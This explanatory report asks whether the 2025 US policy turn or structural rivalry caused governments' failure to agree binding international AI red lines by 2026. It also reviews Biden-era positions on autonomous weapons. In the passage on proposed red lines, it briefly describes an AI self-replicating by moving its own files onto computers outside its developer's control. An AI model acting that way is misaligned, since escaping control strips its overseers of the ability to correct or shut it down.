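# US leadership and structural causes in the failure to agree binding international AI red lines

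## What governments were asked to agree, and where matters stood in December 2026

International AI red lines are proposed bans, to be agreed between governments, on certain AI behaviours and uses. In September 2025 a campaign of scientists, former political leaders and civil-society groups asked governments to reach such an agreement by the end of 2026. As of 5 December 2026 they had not, and no treaty banned a specified AI behaviour or use in the countries that build the most capable systems. Governments had signed declarations, opened a yearly discussion of AI at the United Nations, and ordered the drafting of a text on autonomous weapons, leaving its legal force to be decided later.

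Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, write that developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest general-purpose models, while the risks fall on everyone. An agreement that either country stayed out of would therefore fail to cover a large share of those models. The American position changed sharply in January 2025, when the second Trump administration took office and began to undo Joe Biden's AI rules. That September, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the speech as a sharper break with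 earlier American positions than anything other countries said that week.

### What a red line is

A red line is a prohibition on a specified AI behaviour or use that applies to all states and developers. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a September 2025 appeal, apply the term to conduct "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Under ordinary regulation, a regulator can license a risky product once its maker has tested it and added safeguards, but conduct that crosses a red line cannot be licensed.

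The organisers give a dozen or so examples, and three of them convey the range.

One proposed red line would commit states never to give an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons or to make a critical decision in commanding them. It would bind governments and their armed forces however good the system is. The American and Chinese presidents endorsed the idea in 2024, though not in a treaty.

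Another proposed red line, on autonomous self-replication, would prohibit building or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The practical worry is that a model could move its own files to computers outside its developer's control and start running there. Developers would have to test for this ability before release, and somebody would have to decide how much improvement counts as significant.

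Another red line, on impersonation, would prohibit deploying a system that leads people to believe they are dealing with a human being without disclosing that it is a machine. Compliance would be easy, since a notice will usually do, but enforcement would be harder because a very large number of people and firms can deploy a chatbot.

The organisers do not endorse any of these lines in particular and leave the exact wording to talks between scientists and diplomats. They do distinguish limits on use, such as the nuclear and impersonation examples, from limits on behaviour, such as the one on self-replication. Authorities generally cannot enforce a limit on use until somebody has broken it, which is of little help against a model that has already copied itself beyond their control. Schwab and colleagues mapped the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including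 the European Union, and found prohibitions on what people do with a system nearly four times as often as prohibitions on what a system can do.

Diplomats also handle military and civilian AI separately. Military talks focus on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. States discuss these in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any participating state can block a proposal. Civilian talks concern frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, which companies train and sell. The dangers include misuse, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the loss of human control over the system itself. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in September 2025, covers only civilian AI because, as CSIS observed, states preferred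 to keep military uses in security forums.

Civilian and military AI overlap. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, includes a separate section on civilian AI among the threats to peace. A commercial model that helped somebody build a weapon would be both a consumer product and a security problem. The organisers' examples cover both civilian and military AI, so neither the Geneva talks nor the Global Dialogue could produce agreement on all of them.

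### Treaties, declarations and company commitments

A binding agreement, usually a treaty, creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. A state usually joins in stages. By signing, it approves the text and signals that it intends to join. It must then refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out the terms. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, and many constitutions require parliament to approve it. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The terms bind no state until the treaty enters into force, which normally happens once a set number of states have ratified it.

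One treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. States that join take on binding but general duties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not list forbidden behaviours, so it sets no red lines.

A political declaration is a statement of shared intent by governments that creates no legal obligation. Governments issued two prominent ones in autumn 2026. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026). They called for mandatory testing of models before deployment. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could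 set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. This wording is cautious and does not commit any state to building such an institution. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a longer and more firmly worded text, available as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and, in the French presidency's version, as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Signatories "commit" to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and developers commit to install ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training. The text is still a political declaration, with no ratification process and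 no penalty for signatories that do nothing. The governments of the United States and China signed neither text, although the American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the one in Paris.

UN General Assembly resolutions similarly carry political weight but generally do not bind member states.

A voluntary company commitment is weaker still in law, because no state has promised anything. At the Seoul summit in 2024 leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company decides for itself whether a risk is adequately mitigated and may carry on if it thinks so. Such a threshold therefore falls short of a red line as the campaigners define it. In September 2026, after a meeting at the White House, technology executives signed a further accord to police themselves, which Euronews' *AI executives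 sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported as "morally binding". A firm that later abandons such a promise may damage its reputation, but it breaches no international obligation.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly, and manage the campaign. The text is a few paragraphs long. Its signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and make harms such as engineered pandemics and mass manipulation more likely, and that human control will become harder to keep. They want an agreement that builds on existing frameworks and the companies' own commitments, and holds every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. They ask governments to make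 the red lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

By July 2026 the organisers counted more than 300 prominent individuals and more than 90 organisations as supporters, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (the leading prize in computer science) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Chinese supporters include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the model developer Z.ai. The campaign is aimed at governments but collects signatures from individuals and organisations. Most of the politicians it advertises are out of office and cannot commit a state.

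The organisers defend the deadline by arguing that delay leaves less technical and political room for effective action. They cite expert forecasts that AI systems could be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. They also say red lines are feasible because they are the minimum that states can agree on, as even rivals share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would cross their borders. Their precedents include the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention, both negotiated during the Cold War.

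It is less clear whether the campaign wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The signatories ask for an "international agreement", which could include a political declaration, but their demand for enforcement suggests something with legal force. The organisers' answers to common questions support both readings. To explain enforcement, they describe a binding treaty, national laws to implement it, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify compliance. But they ask for much less by the deadline. Either the General Assembly would take up a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing states would issue a joint statement launching treaty negotiations.

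On the modest reading, talks only had to start by the end of 2026. The choice of reading affects how bad the failure looks. Fifteen months is very little time to negotiate a treaty with verification, let alone bring it into force. A resolution or a joint statement is easier to get, since neither needs the consent of Washington, Moscow or Beijing. The September call and the Paris Declaration do not meet even this lower standard, because neither opens treaty negotiations.

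### Where matters stood on 5 December 2026

| Date | Event | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | UNESCO's 193 member states call for a ban on AI social scoring and mass surveillance | Non-binding recommendation |
| November 2023 | Governments, the US and China included, issue the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Political declaration |
| May 2024 | Leading AI companies make the Seoul commitments | Company commitment |
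| 5 September 2024 | The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature | Treaty |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans should control nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| January–February 2025 | The new US administration revokes Biden's AI order, then declines to sign the Paris summit declaration | National decisions |
| September 2025 | Campaigners launch the Global Call; the UN opens its Global Dialogue on AI | Appeal; discussion forum |
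| 21 September 2026 | Leaders from twenty countries call for control of frontier models | Political declaration |
| 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration | Political declaration |
| 21 November 2026 | CCW states order the drafting of an instrument on autonomous weapons | Drafting mandate, legal force undecided |
| 24 November 2026 | Press reports that the UN secretary-general wants a global AI framework within a year | Appeal |

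Some prohibitions are legally binding within particular territories. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans uses that its legislators classed as an unacceptable risk. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues had recorded by the end of July 2026 were in binding law, and outside the EU none of the jurisdictions they studied legally required developers to evaluate their models. Older treaties still apply to AI, so a state that used an AI model to develop a biological weapon would breach the Biological Weapons Convention. But governments still have no binding international agreement that names and forbids an AI behaviour or use, and they have set up no international body to check compliance.

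The CCW's members will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons, and only then decide whether it should be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Their mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Russia had refused the word "negotiate" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). On AI risks more broadly, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has asked countries to develop an inclusive global framework within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). That would put the target in late 2027, well after the campaigners' date.

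The most prominent meeting still to come before their deadline is the G20 leaders' summit on 14 and 15 December. President Trump will host it at Trump National Doral, his family's resort in the Miami area. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts expect AI to be a major topic. One of the three themes in *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) is support for "super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone". The American agenda does not include new limits on AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members to create no new bodies for governing AI, while Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation against safety. Earlier in the year, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi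 meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said the United States had hollowed out the summit's agenda and saw it chiefly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. The leaders may yet announce something on AI in Miami, but a G20 communiqué is a political declaration and cannot bind the governments that agree to it.

Did the change in US leadership and policy in January 2025 prevent binding limits that governments could otherwise have agreed on? Or would great-power rivalry and the commercial stakes have prevented them under any likely US administration, so that the change at most made the failure happen sooner?

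## The two explanations and what each would have to show

Supporters of the contingent explanation hold that governments could have agreed binding limits on AI, and that the change of US leadership in January 2025 stopped them. They have to defend three premises:

1. An agreement was achievable. Negotiators could have written a text with real prohibitions in it that the necessary states would have accepted by the end of 2026.
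2. A different US government would have pursued it. Without the 2025 policy turn, Washington would have proposed binding limits, or at least joined talks that others had started.
3. Other states were ready to follow. Depending on the agreement, that means allies with AI ambitions of their own, or China, or Russia as well.

All of this has to hold at once. A president who wanted a treaty with China could not have got one if Beijing refused to sign.

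Supporters of the structural explanation hold that rivalry, commercial stakes and similar lasting conditions would have prevented agreement anyway. Their premises are:

1. The obstacles existed before January 2025, so the policy turn cannot have created them.
2. They would have constrained any US government likely to hold office, of either party.
3. They were enough on their own to block an agreement.

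The rivalry between the US and China clearly predates 2025. Brookings, a Washington think tank, traced it in an analysis from the summer of 2024. Trump's first administration restricted sales to the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019 and to the chipmaker SMIC in 2020, and Biden then went much further with controls on advanced chips. It is harder to show that rivalry was enough to block agreement, because Washington and Moscow signed arms treaties in the middle of the Cold War. The red-lines campaigners cite that period for this reason. A supporter of the structural explanation therefore has to say what makes AI different, whether that is its commercial value, the difficulty of checking compliance or how quickly it changes.

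Refuting one explanation does not establish the other. Governments might have failed simply because the campaigners' deadline left them too little time. Both explanations could also be partly right. Suppose, for illustration, that binding limits had a 20% chance without the policy turn and a 1% chance with it. The turn would then have removed most of the chance of agreement, and campaigners would have good reason to resent it, but failure would still have been the more likely result with or without it.

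### Testing a claim about what did not happen

Nobody can rerun 2025 with another president. *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) describes two ways to test a causal claim when researchers cannot experiment. They can compare the case with other real cases, or they can imagine the same case without the supposed cause and argue about what would have followed. Anyone who blames the policy turn for the failure is already doing the second, usually without spelling it out. Fearon's basic demand is that they state explicitly what would have happened instead.

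Tetlock and Belkin (2020, first published 1996) proposed criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones. Levy's *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015) summarises and extends them. Much of the advice is to change as little history as possible, name the mechanism, and look for other things that should be true if the mechanism is real.

Levy's example of a small change is Al Gore winning the US election of 2000, which a few ballots in Florida could have brought about. Replacing one leader with another leaves the economy, the party system and foreign rivals roughly as they were. A victory for Kamala Harris in November 2024 would also be a small change, since the vote was close in the states that decided the election. Removing the rivalry between China and the United States would not be, because so much else would have to differ.

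A change can be easy to imagine and still have made no difference. Levy describes a book-length study in which Frank Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, the intelligence failures and the public mood, and concluded that Gore, as president, would probably have invaded Iraq too. Many people assume he would not have, and scholars dispute Harvey's conclusion. Judging what a Harris presidency would have changed requires the same kind of study, of what she and her likely officials wanted and what they could have achieved.

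The imagined change must also fit with everything the argument holds fixed, a requirement that Fearon, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls cotenability. A Harris presidency would have brought in different officials and different relations with Congress, but the Chinese company DeepSeek would still have existed. Its R1 model caused record losses in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares in January 2025, as Kraus (2025) recalls in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. Harris would have faced the same shock in her first days, along with the calls to race China that followed. The red-lines campaign is harder to hold fixed because it began eight months after the policy turn, and its organisers might have asked for something else, or asked sooner, if the government in Washington had been friendlier.

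Naming the mechanism means tracing the steps from a different president to a treaty. Washington would have had to propose or accept talks, other governments to agree on prohibitions, negotiators to settle how to check compliance, and enough states to ratify. Levy notes that the probability of a long chain is the product of the probabilities of its links. If, to take an invented figure, each of these four steps had a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of a treaty would have been 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. An argument can therefore look plausible at every step even though the outcome it describes is unlikely.

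The structural explanation also has to show how a cause such as great-power rivalry leads a president or a Senate to turn down a proposal. Researchers can look for the reasons behind those decisions.

Fearon discusses a close parallel, the Brazilian military coup of 1964. The political scientist Alfred Stepan argued that economic and social conditions had made a coup possible but had left the president, João Goulart, some room to avoid it. Goulart pushed for reforms that lost him military and middle-class allies, then treated mutinous sailors leniently, which turned senior officers towards a coup. Stepan gave these choices more causal weight than the conditions. Fearon objects that Stepan never worked out in enough detail what would have happened had Goulart been more cautious. If no civilian could have governed through the country's political deadlock, the conditions deserve more of the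 blame. A supporter of the contingent explanation faces the same objection and has to show that a willing American president would have had room to act.

The two explanations also predict different diplomatic records. If the contingent explanation is right, Biden's officials should have been working towards binding limits or at least keeping the option open, other governments should have supported limits until Washington turned against them, and US–China talks should have been making progress before January 2025. If the structural explanation is right, Biden's officials should already have avoided obligations on American companies and armed forces, other governments should have begun to withdraw their support for their own reasons, and talks with China should have achieved little under either president. Some of the best-known evidence, such as the Trump administration's refusal to sign the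 Paris summit declaration in February 2025, is consistent with what both explanations predict and so does not help to decide between them.

### Decisive causes, hastening causes and overdetermination

Suppose a family plans an afternoon picnic, but the host wakes with a fever and calls it off at breakfast. If the weather stays fine, the fever was the decisive cause, because the picnic would otherwise have taken place. If a storm arrives at noon, the fever was a hastening cause, because the storm would have stopped the picnic anyway. The fever only moved the cancellation from noon to breakfast. If the storm has already started at breakfast, the cancellation is overdetermined, because either the fever or the storm would have been enough on its own.

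For red lines, the outcome to explain is the failure to agree by a certain date. The policy turn was decisive if governments would otherwise have reached an agreement. It was a hastening cause, making an eventual failure apparent sooner, if they would otherwise have opened talks, argued through 2025 and 2026, and then failed to agree on inspections or to win Senate approval.

Levy illustrates this possibility with the Vietcong's 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku, which many accounts treat as an important cause of US escalation in Vietnam. The presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy compared such attacks to streetcars, because anyone who misses one can soon catch another. Levy therefore asks whether some later event would have led to the same outcome. A supporter of the contingent explanation likewise has to show that if Trump had not refused, no other refusal would have followed.

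If the policy turn and the rivalry with China were each enough to prevent agreement, the failure was overdetermined, and neither can be blamed as the decisive cause, because removing either one would still have left no agreement. In that case, neither a different president nor a thaw with China under the president actually in office would have produced a treaty.

### Which alternative, and which agreement

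Much of the disagreement comes from leaving the imagined alternative vague. At least three versions of the United States are worth keeping apart.

Under a *frozen policy*, Washington keeps every Biden-era position as it stood in January 2025. This version is the easiest to study because the documents exist, but it is unrealistic because no government would have left its policy unchanged through 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in May that even the Trump administration was considering AI oversight broadly similar to the Biden policies it had once criticised. Singer (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote the same month that 2026 was "a much better time than 2024" for US–China diplomacy on AI. Biden's record may therefore understate what his party would have done later.

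A *free successor* is a Democratic president, presumably Harris, who inherits Biden's positions and can react to the events of 2026. This is the smallest realistic change to history and the fairest test of the contingent explanation, but it is harder to document because Harris never had to decide. The Trump administration's reaction is indirect evidence. In June 2026 Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that the administration saw possible benefits in working with partners on some issues but still opposed global standards. Evidently, a government can be alarmed about AI at home and still be unwilling to accept rules from abroad. This evidence is weak because the administration had objected to international AI governance from the start, and a Democratic one might have reacted differently.

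A *treaty champion* is a United States that makes binding red lines a priority and offers concessions to get them. A different election result would not have been enough to produce one, since neither party's candidate campaigned on such a treaty. The case is still the hardest test of the claim that structural conditions were sufficient to prevent agreement. If even a treaty champion would have failed, those conditions were clearly sufficient. If it would have succeeded, the structural explanation could still hold, because it concerns likely US governments and a treaty champion was unlikely.

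There are also four kinds of agreement to distinguish. A *universal treaty* would bind the United States, China, Russia and most other countries. A *binding US–China agreement* would cover only those two countries. A *binding treaty among willing states* would include the United States and probably leave China out. A *non-binding agreement on red lines* would name forbidden conduct without creating legal duties. For each combination, the table lists what would have to be true for governments to have reached that outcome by the end of 2026.

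| Outcome | Frozen policy | Free successor | Treaty champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty | Biden's officials already wanted one, and China and Russia would have joined | The events of 2026 would have persuaded the president, the Senate, Beijing and Moscow | US concessions would have overcome Chinese and Russian objections in under two years |
| Binding US–China agreement | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was a step towards legal obligations | Both governments would have come to fear an AI disaster more than losing the race | Beijing would have accepted inspections if Washington accepted them too |
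| Binding treaty among willing states, including the US | Washington would have bound its own companies while China's stayed free | Congress and allies would have accepted that risk after the events of 2026 | Allies would have followed despite their hopes for their own AI industries |
| Non-binding agreement on red lines | Biden's officials would have endorsed named prohibitions beyond nuclear command | Washington would have joined declarations like the one in Paris and added prohibitions | A US decision and a group of willing partners would have been enough |

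The contingent explanation is hardest to defend at the top left of the table and easiest at the bottom right. Two people can therefore seem to disagree when both are right. One might say that Trump wrecked an agreement, meaning a declaration naming forbidden uses that a Harris administration might well have signed, while the other says that no agreement was ever possible, meaning a universal treaty with inspections. Only the three binding outcomes bear directly on the question of binding limits. A non-binding agreement still matters because it would have met part of what the campaigners wanted, and because governments sometimes turn declarations into treaties later.

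The binding outcomes also differ in the domestic approval they require. A president can avoid the two-thirds vote in the Senate by making an executive agreement, but only within the president's own powers and existing law. A promise about who may authorise a nuclear launch might fit within those limits, but a ban on certain kinds of model training by private companies would probably require Congress to pass a law.

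### Who defends which explanation

The most developed structural case is *The Early Death of International AI Governance* by Leicht, who writes on AI policy. Leicht argues that no major AI power had a real incentive to propose terms the others could accept. An agreement on frontier models would be close to worthless without the United States, but Washington needs little from other countries on AI. It could restrain its companies through its own laws, and it wants help from other governments on matters besides AI, such as manufacturing, military bases and intelligence.

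China could propose a treaty of its own, but countries that backed it would risk losing access to American chips and models. Middle powers have little leverage, and Leicht thinks their governments know less about AI than the US and Chinese governments they would be trying to constrain. A proposal from middle powers could also look like an attempt to catch up with the leaders.

The need to check compliance makes a binding agreement harder for both great powers to accept. Inspectors might need access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), details of its training, or records of chip shipments, all of which governments increasingly guard as strategic secrets. Leicht accepts that researchers have made verification more technically feasible, but doubts that this would reassure governments that deeply distrust each other.

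Leicht adds that governments change their minds about how much AI matters faster than diplomats can write treaties. The European Union's AI Act began as technical product regulation. Once AI became politically prominent, national leaders reopened compromises that their officials had already settled, and the law almost failed. Leicht expects treaty negotiators to meet the same trouble each time another government starts to take AI seriously, and therefore expects agreements to come after a shock and to be narrow and hurried. The model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible once Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little use for more ships.

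Only some of this counts as structural. Leicht wrote after Trump had returned to office, and concedes that there has been "a real doctrinal shift in US foreign policy". Washington once made concessions to build organisations such as NATO and the World Trade Organization, and now refuses even small ones. A Democratic president might not have shared that attitude, so it is not a constraint on any likely government. The points about secrecy and American self-sufficiency do not depend on who is president. Leicht's expectation about shocks also leaves room for leadership to matter, because if a crisis briefly makes agreement possible, the outcome depends a good deal on who is president at the time.

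Opponents of treaties reach a similar conclusion and welcome it. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published nine days after Trump's inauguration, argue that rivals would cheat and that companies would refuse inspectors the access they need. They write that nuclear inspectors could track scarce, bulky components, whereas the cost of training advanced models is falling quickly. They want the United States to stay out of such treaties, so their claim that treaties cannot work deserves some suspicion. Still, none of their reasoning depends on Trump being president, and senators could have used the same arguments against a treaty sent by a President Harris.

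The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) makes a more modest structural claim. After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, it argued that AI is harder to negotiate than tariffs because the technology has military uses, changes quickly and matters to each side's wider strategy. This supports the view that lasting obstacles exist, but does not show that they were enough on their own to prevent a binding agreement.

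Kraus draws on both explanations. In August 2025, Kraus named the Trump administration's influence as "chief among" several forces that had led liberal democracies to stop emphasising AI safety, ahead of geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's commercial success. As evidence, Kraus lists Biden-era efforts that faded in 2025. The United States had introduced the first major General Assembly resolution on AI, signed the Council of Europe convention and promoted a declaration on military AI. Biden had also agreed with Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, described the G7's code of conduct for developers as "built heavily upon" voluntary promises that companies had made to the White House.

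Kraus also says that the administration alone cannot explain the shift, partly because France had begun to turn against strict rules before Trump's election. That shift is a change of emphasis in many forums, which is different from failing to agree binding red lines. Most of the Biden-era efforts on the list created no legal duties, and in the one treaty among them, American negotiators sought exemptions for private companies. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of Biden's talks with China modest. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* likewise describes what the second Trump administration abandoned as an effort to win commitments from companies around the world. These sources give good grounds for thinking that the world lost a cooperative American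 government through the policy turn, but much weaker grounds for thinking that this government was on its way to a binding treaty.

Levy's warning about ranking causes applies here. A dropped pass in the last minute may lose a football match, but many earlier plays also explain the score. Similarly, the Trump administration could be the largest single influence on the change of tone without being the decisive cause of the failure to agree a treaty.

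People who stress leadership often put the missed chance in 2026. After Xi's visit to the White House that September, Prescott (2026) argued in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that Trump had passed up an opportunity and that the summit might come to look like a fatal blunder. The article's summary spreads the blame across Washington, Beijing and the AI industry. It is debatable how much of a chance there was. Three days before the meeting, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) told readers in *AI Safety* to expect little agreement.

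Some evidence suggests that other states were willing to agree red lines. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. This fits the contingent explanation, in which Washington was the obstacle. But a leader can call for safeguards in public without taking on any obligation when the other side is sure to refuse, and Xi did not have to say whether inspectors could visit Chinese laboratories.

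Leadership could also matter without a Democrat in office. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May 2026 column on the conservative site Townhall, noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named the weaponisation of AI and "runaway AI" as risks for the two presidents to address. If the column is right about Trump's leverage, the structural constraints were weaker than Leicht thinks. The fault would then lie in how Trump used that leverage in 2026, which is a different criticism from the one about January 2025.

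The organisers of the red-lines campaign defend only part of the contingent explanation. They argue that even rivals share an interest in avoiding disaster, which supports the premise that an agreement was achievable but does not show that a President Harris would have sought one.

### What observers expected before the election

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Levy notes that events once thought very unlikely, such as the end of the Cold War, can look overdetermined in hindsight. Forecasts made before November 2024 offer some protection against this bias, because the forecasters did not know who would win the US presidential election or what the winner would do.

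Brookings analysts expected Harris to keep most of Biden's policies and probably to continue the dialogue with China. Unless Congress acted, she would have had to rely on existing executive powers, as Biden did. Under Trump, the analysts found it hard to imagine official talks with Beijing continuing uninterrupted, and even harder to imagine shared rules for advanced AI, except where both sides wanted to avoid accidental escalation. They therefore expected the candidates to differ more on dialogue than on law.

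A commentary published during the same campaign, The Diplomat's *Despite Trump’s Harsh Rhetoric, He Would Likely Bring a Respite*, predicted that Washington would try to hold back Chinese AI whoever won, and that Harris would be better at it because allies trusted her more. This complicates the contingent explanation. Her skill at rallying allies would have helped her build a treaty among willing states, but if she had used it to cut China off from chips and capital, as the commentary expected, a binding agreement with Beijing would have become less likely.

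*The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024), published by Carnegie Europe a month before the US election, contains elements of both explanations. Csernatoni was unsure that a unified international framework was achievable, given governments' rivalry and differing values. She also warned that the election could undo progress on the Council of Europe convention. She thought the prospects for stronger regulation at the coming Paris summit were already dimmer because the French organisers had played down safety in favour of economic growth.

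Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), published the day before the US presidential election, predicted that security concerns, the technology industry's aims and competition with China would heavily influence either president, and that Congress would probably be deadlocked. It argued that the candidates differed over the government's role in setting standards, and expressed doubt that Trump could rally allies as Harris might.

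None of these four analyses forecast that a Harris victory would lead to binding international limits on AI, and none put a probability on a treaty. All four predicted continued rivalry, which supports the structural premise that the obstacles would have constrained either candidate. They were written before the result, so hindsight did not shape that prediction. But they were comparisons of the candidates, with little reason to discuss a treaty that neither had proposed. They were also written before AI became as alarming as it was by 2026. Brookings was pessimistic about official talks under Trump, yet AI was on the agenda when he met Xi in May 2026. Forecasters who underestimated how far events could push Trump may have made the same mistake about Harris.

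## What the Biden administration sought

Between 2021 and January 2025, the Biden administration opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote voluntary rules for military AI and led a non-binding UN resolution on civilian AI. It also signed one binding treaty, after working to keep private companies largely outside its scope. If US policy had not changed, the United States would have held these positions in 2025 and 2026. A President Harris would also have started from them, though she could have changed them.

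### Autonomous weapons

American opposition to a treaty on autonomous weapons predates the Biden administration. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, cites press coverage from March 2019, during Trump's first term, that listed the United States, Britain and Russia among the opponents.

Biden's officials continued to oppose a binding ban on "killer robots". In December 2021, Josh Dorosin of the State Department told delegates in Geneva that a "non-binding code of conduct" was the best way to make progress. Indian officials reportedly opposed a binding ban as well, while dozens of other countries supported one (Bowden, 2021, *Biden administration won't back ban on 'killer robots' used in war*).

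In March 2023, the U.S. State Department explained its reasoning more fully to the news site Breaking Defense. The month before, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states had called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument that included prohibitions. Asked about the idea, the department replied that it was "not the right time" to begin. It said a negotiation would probably fail because governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they wanted to solve. It wanted the Geneva group to first work out how the existing law of war applies to these weapons.

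Governments had a substantive disagreement about how to define an autonomous weapon. Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* explains that a broad definition could include an ordinary landmine, which goes off without any human decision. China had proposed a very narrow definition, covering only indiscriminate lethal systems that no human oversees or can switch off. The American Aegis and Patriot air defences fall between the two, since both have automatic modes in which a computer selects incoming threats and fires at them. Washington therefore had a practical interest in which definition negotiators chose.

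Negotiators often settle definitions during talks, so disagreement about them is a better reason to expect hard talks than to refuse to start. American officials also objected to a treaty for reasons unrelated to timing. They feared it would hold back useful technology in countries that obeyed it while others cheated, a worry that better definitions would not have removed. They also feared it would miss dangerous software that is not a weapon, such as a program that mistakes a hospital for a military base.

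In March 2022 the United States joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in submitting principles and good practices to the Geneva group. In May 2023 the same six countries and Poland submitted "draft articles", which looked more like a treaty and included a section on prohibited weapons. Other articles covered distinguishing civilians from fighters, keeping civilian harm proportionate, taking precautions and holding people accountable.

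The seven governments had compiled these articles from conclusions the group had already adopted by consensus, and intended them to clarify the existing law of war. For example, a weapon that its users cannot direct at a military target is unlawful with or without AI. A country that accepted the whole text would therefore have given up little or nothing it could lawfully do before. The group adopted neither the articles nor any rival proposal, and settled for four sets of non-binding conclusions.

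The Biden administration left open the possibility of a treaty. In November 2023 the CCW's members told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument while leaving its legal nature open. The United States could have blocked that mandate, as any member could, but did not. Guterres had asked states that year to conclude a binding ban by 2026, but Washington never adopted that goal.

### The Political Declaration on military AI

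The administration put more effort into a voluntary text. At a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023, it presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covered all military AI, not only weapons.

The first version listed twelve practices. States would test systems rigorously, define each system's purpose in advance, and be able to shut down any that did not behave as intended. Senior officials would review the most consequential uses, and engineers would build systems that others could audit. States would keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons.

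Most of this was existing Pentagon policy, rewritten so that other armed forces could adopt it. The State Department said the United States had committed to all the practices and had published policies for carrying them out. Following the declaration meant more change for other governments than for the United States.

By October 2023 the State Department had announced no endorsements. The following month it issued a revised version with ten measures instead of twelve. The revision also widened the subject from AI that enables "autonomous systems" to AI that enables "autonomous functions and systems". beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces the February text, and AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* contains the revised one.

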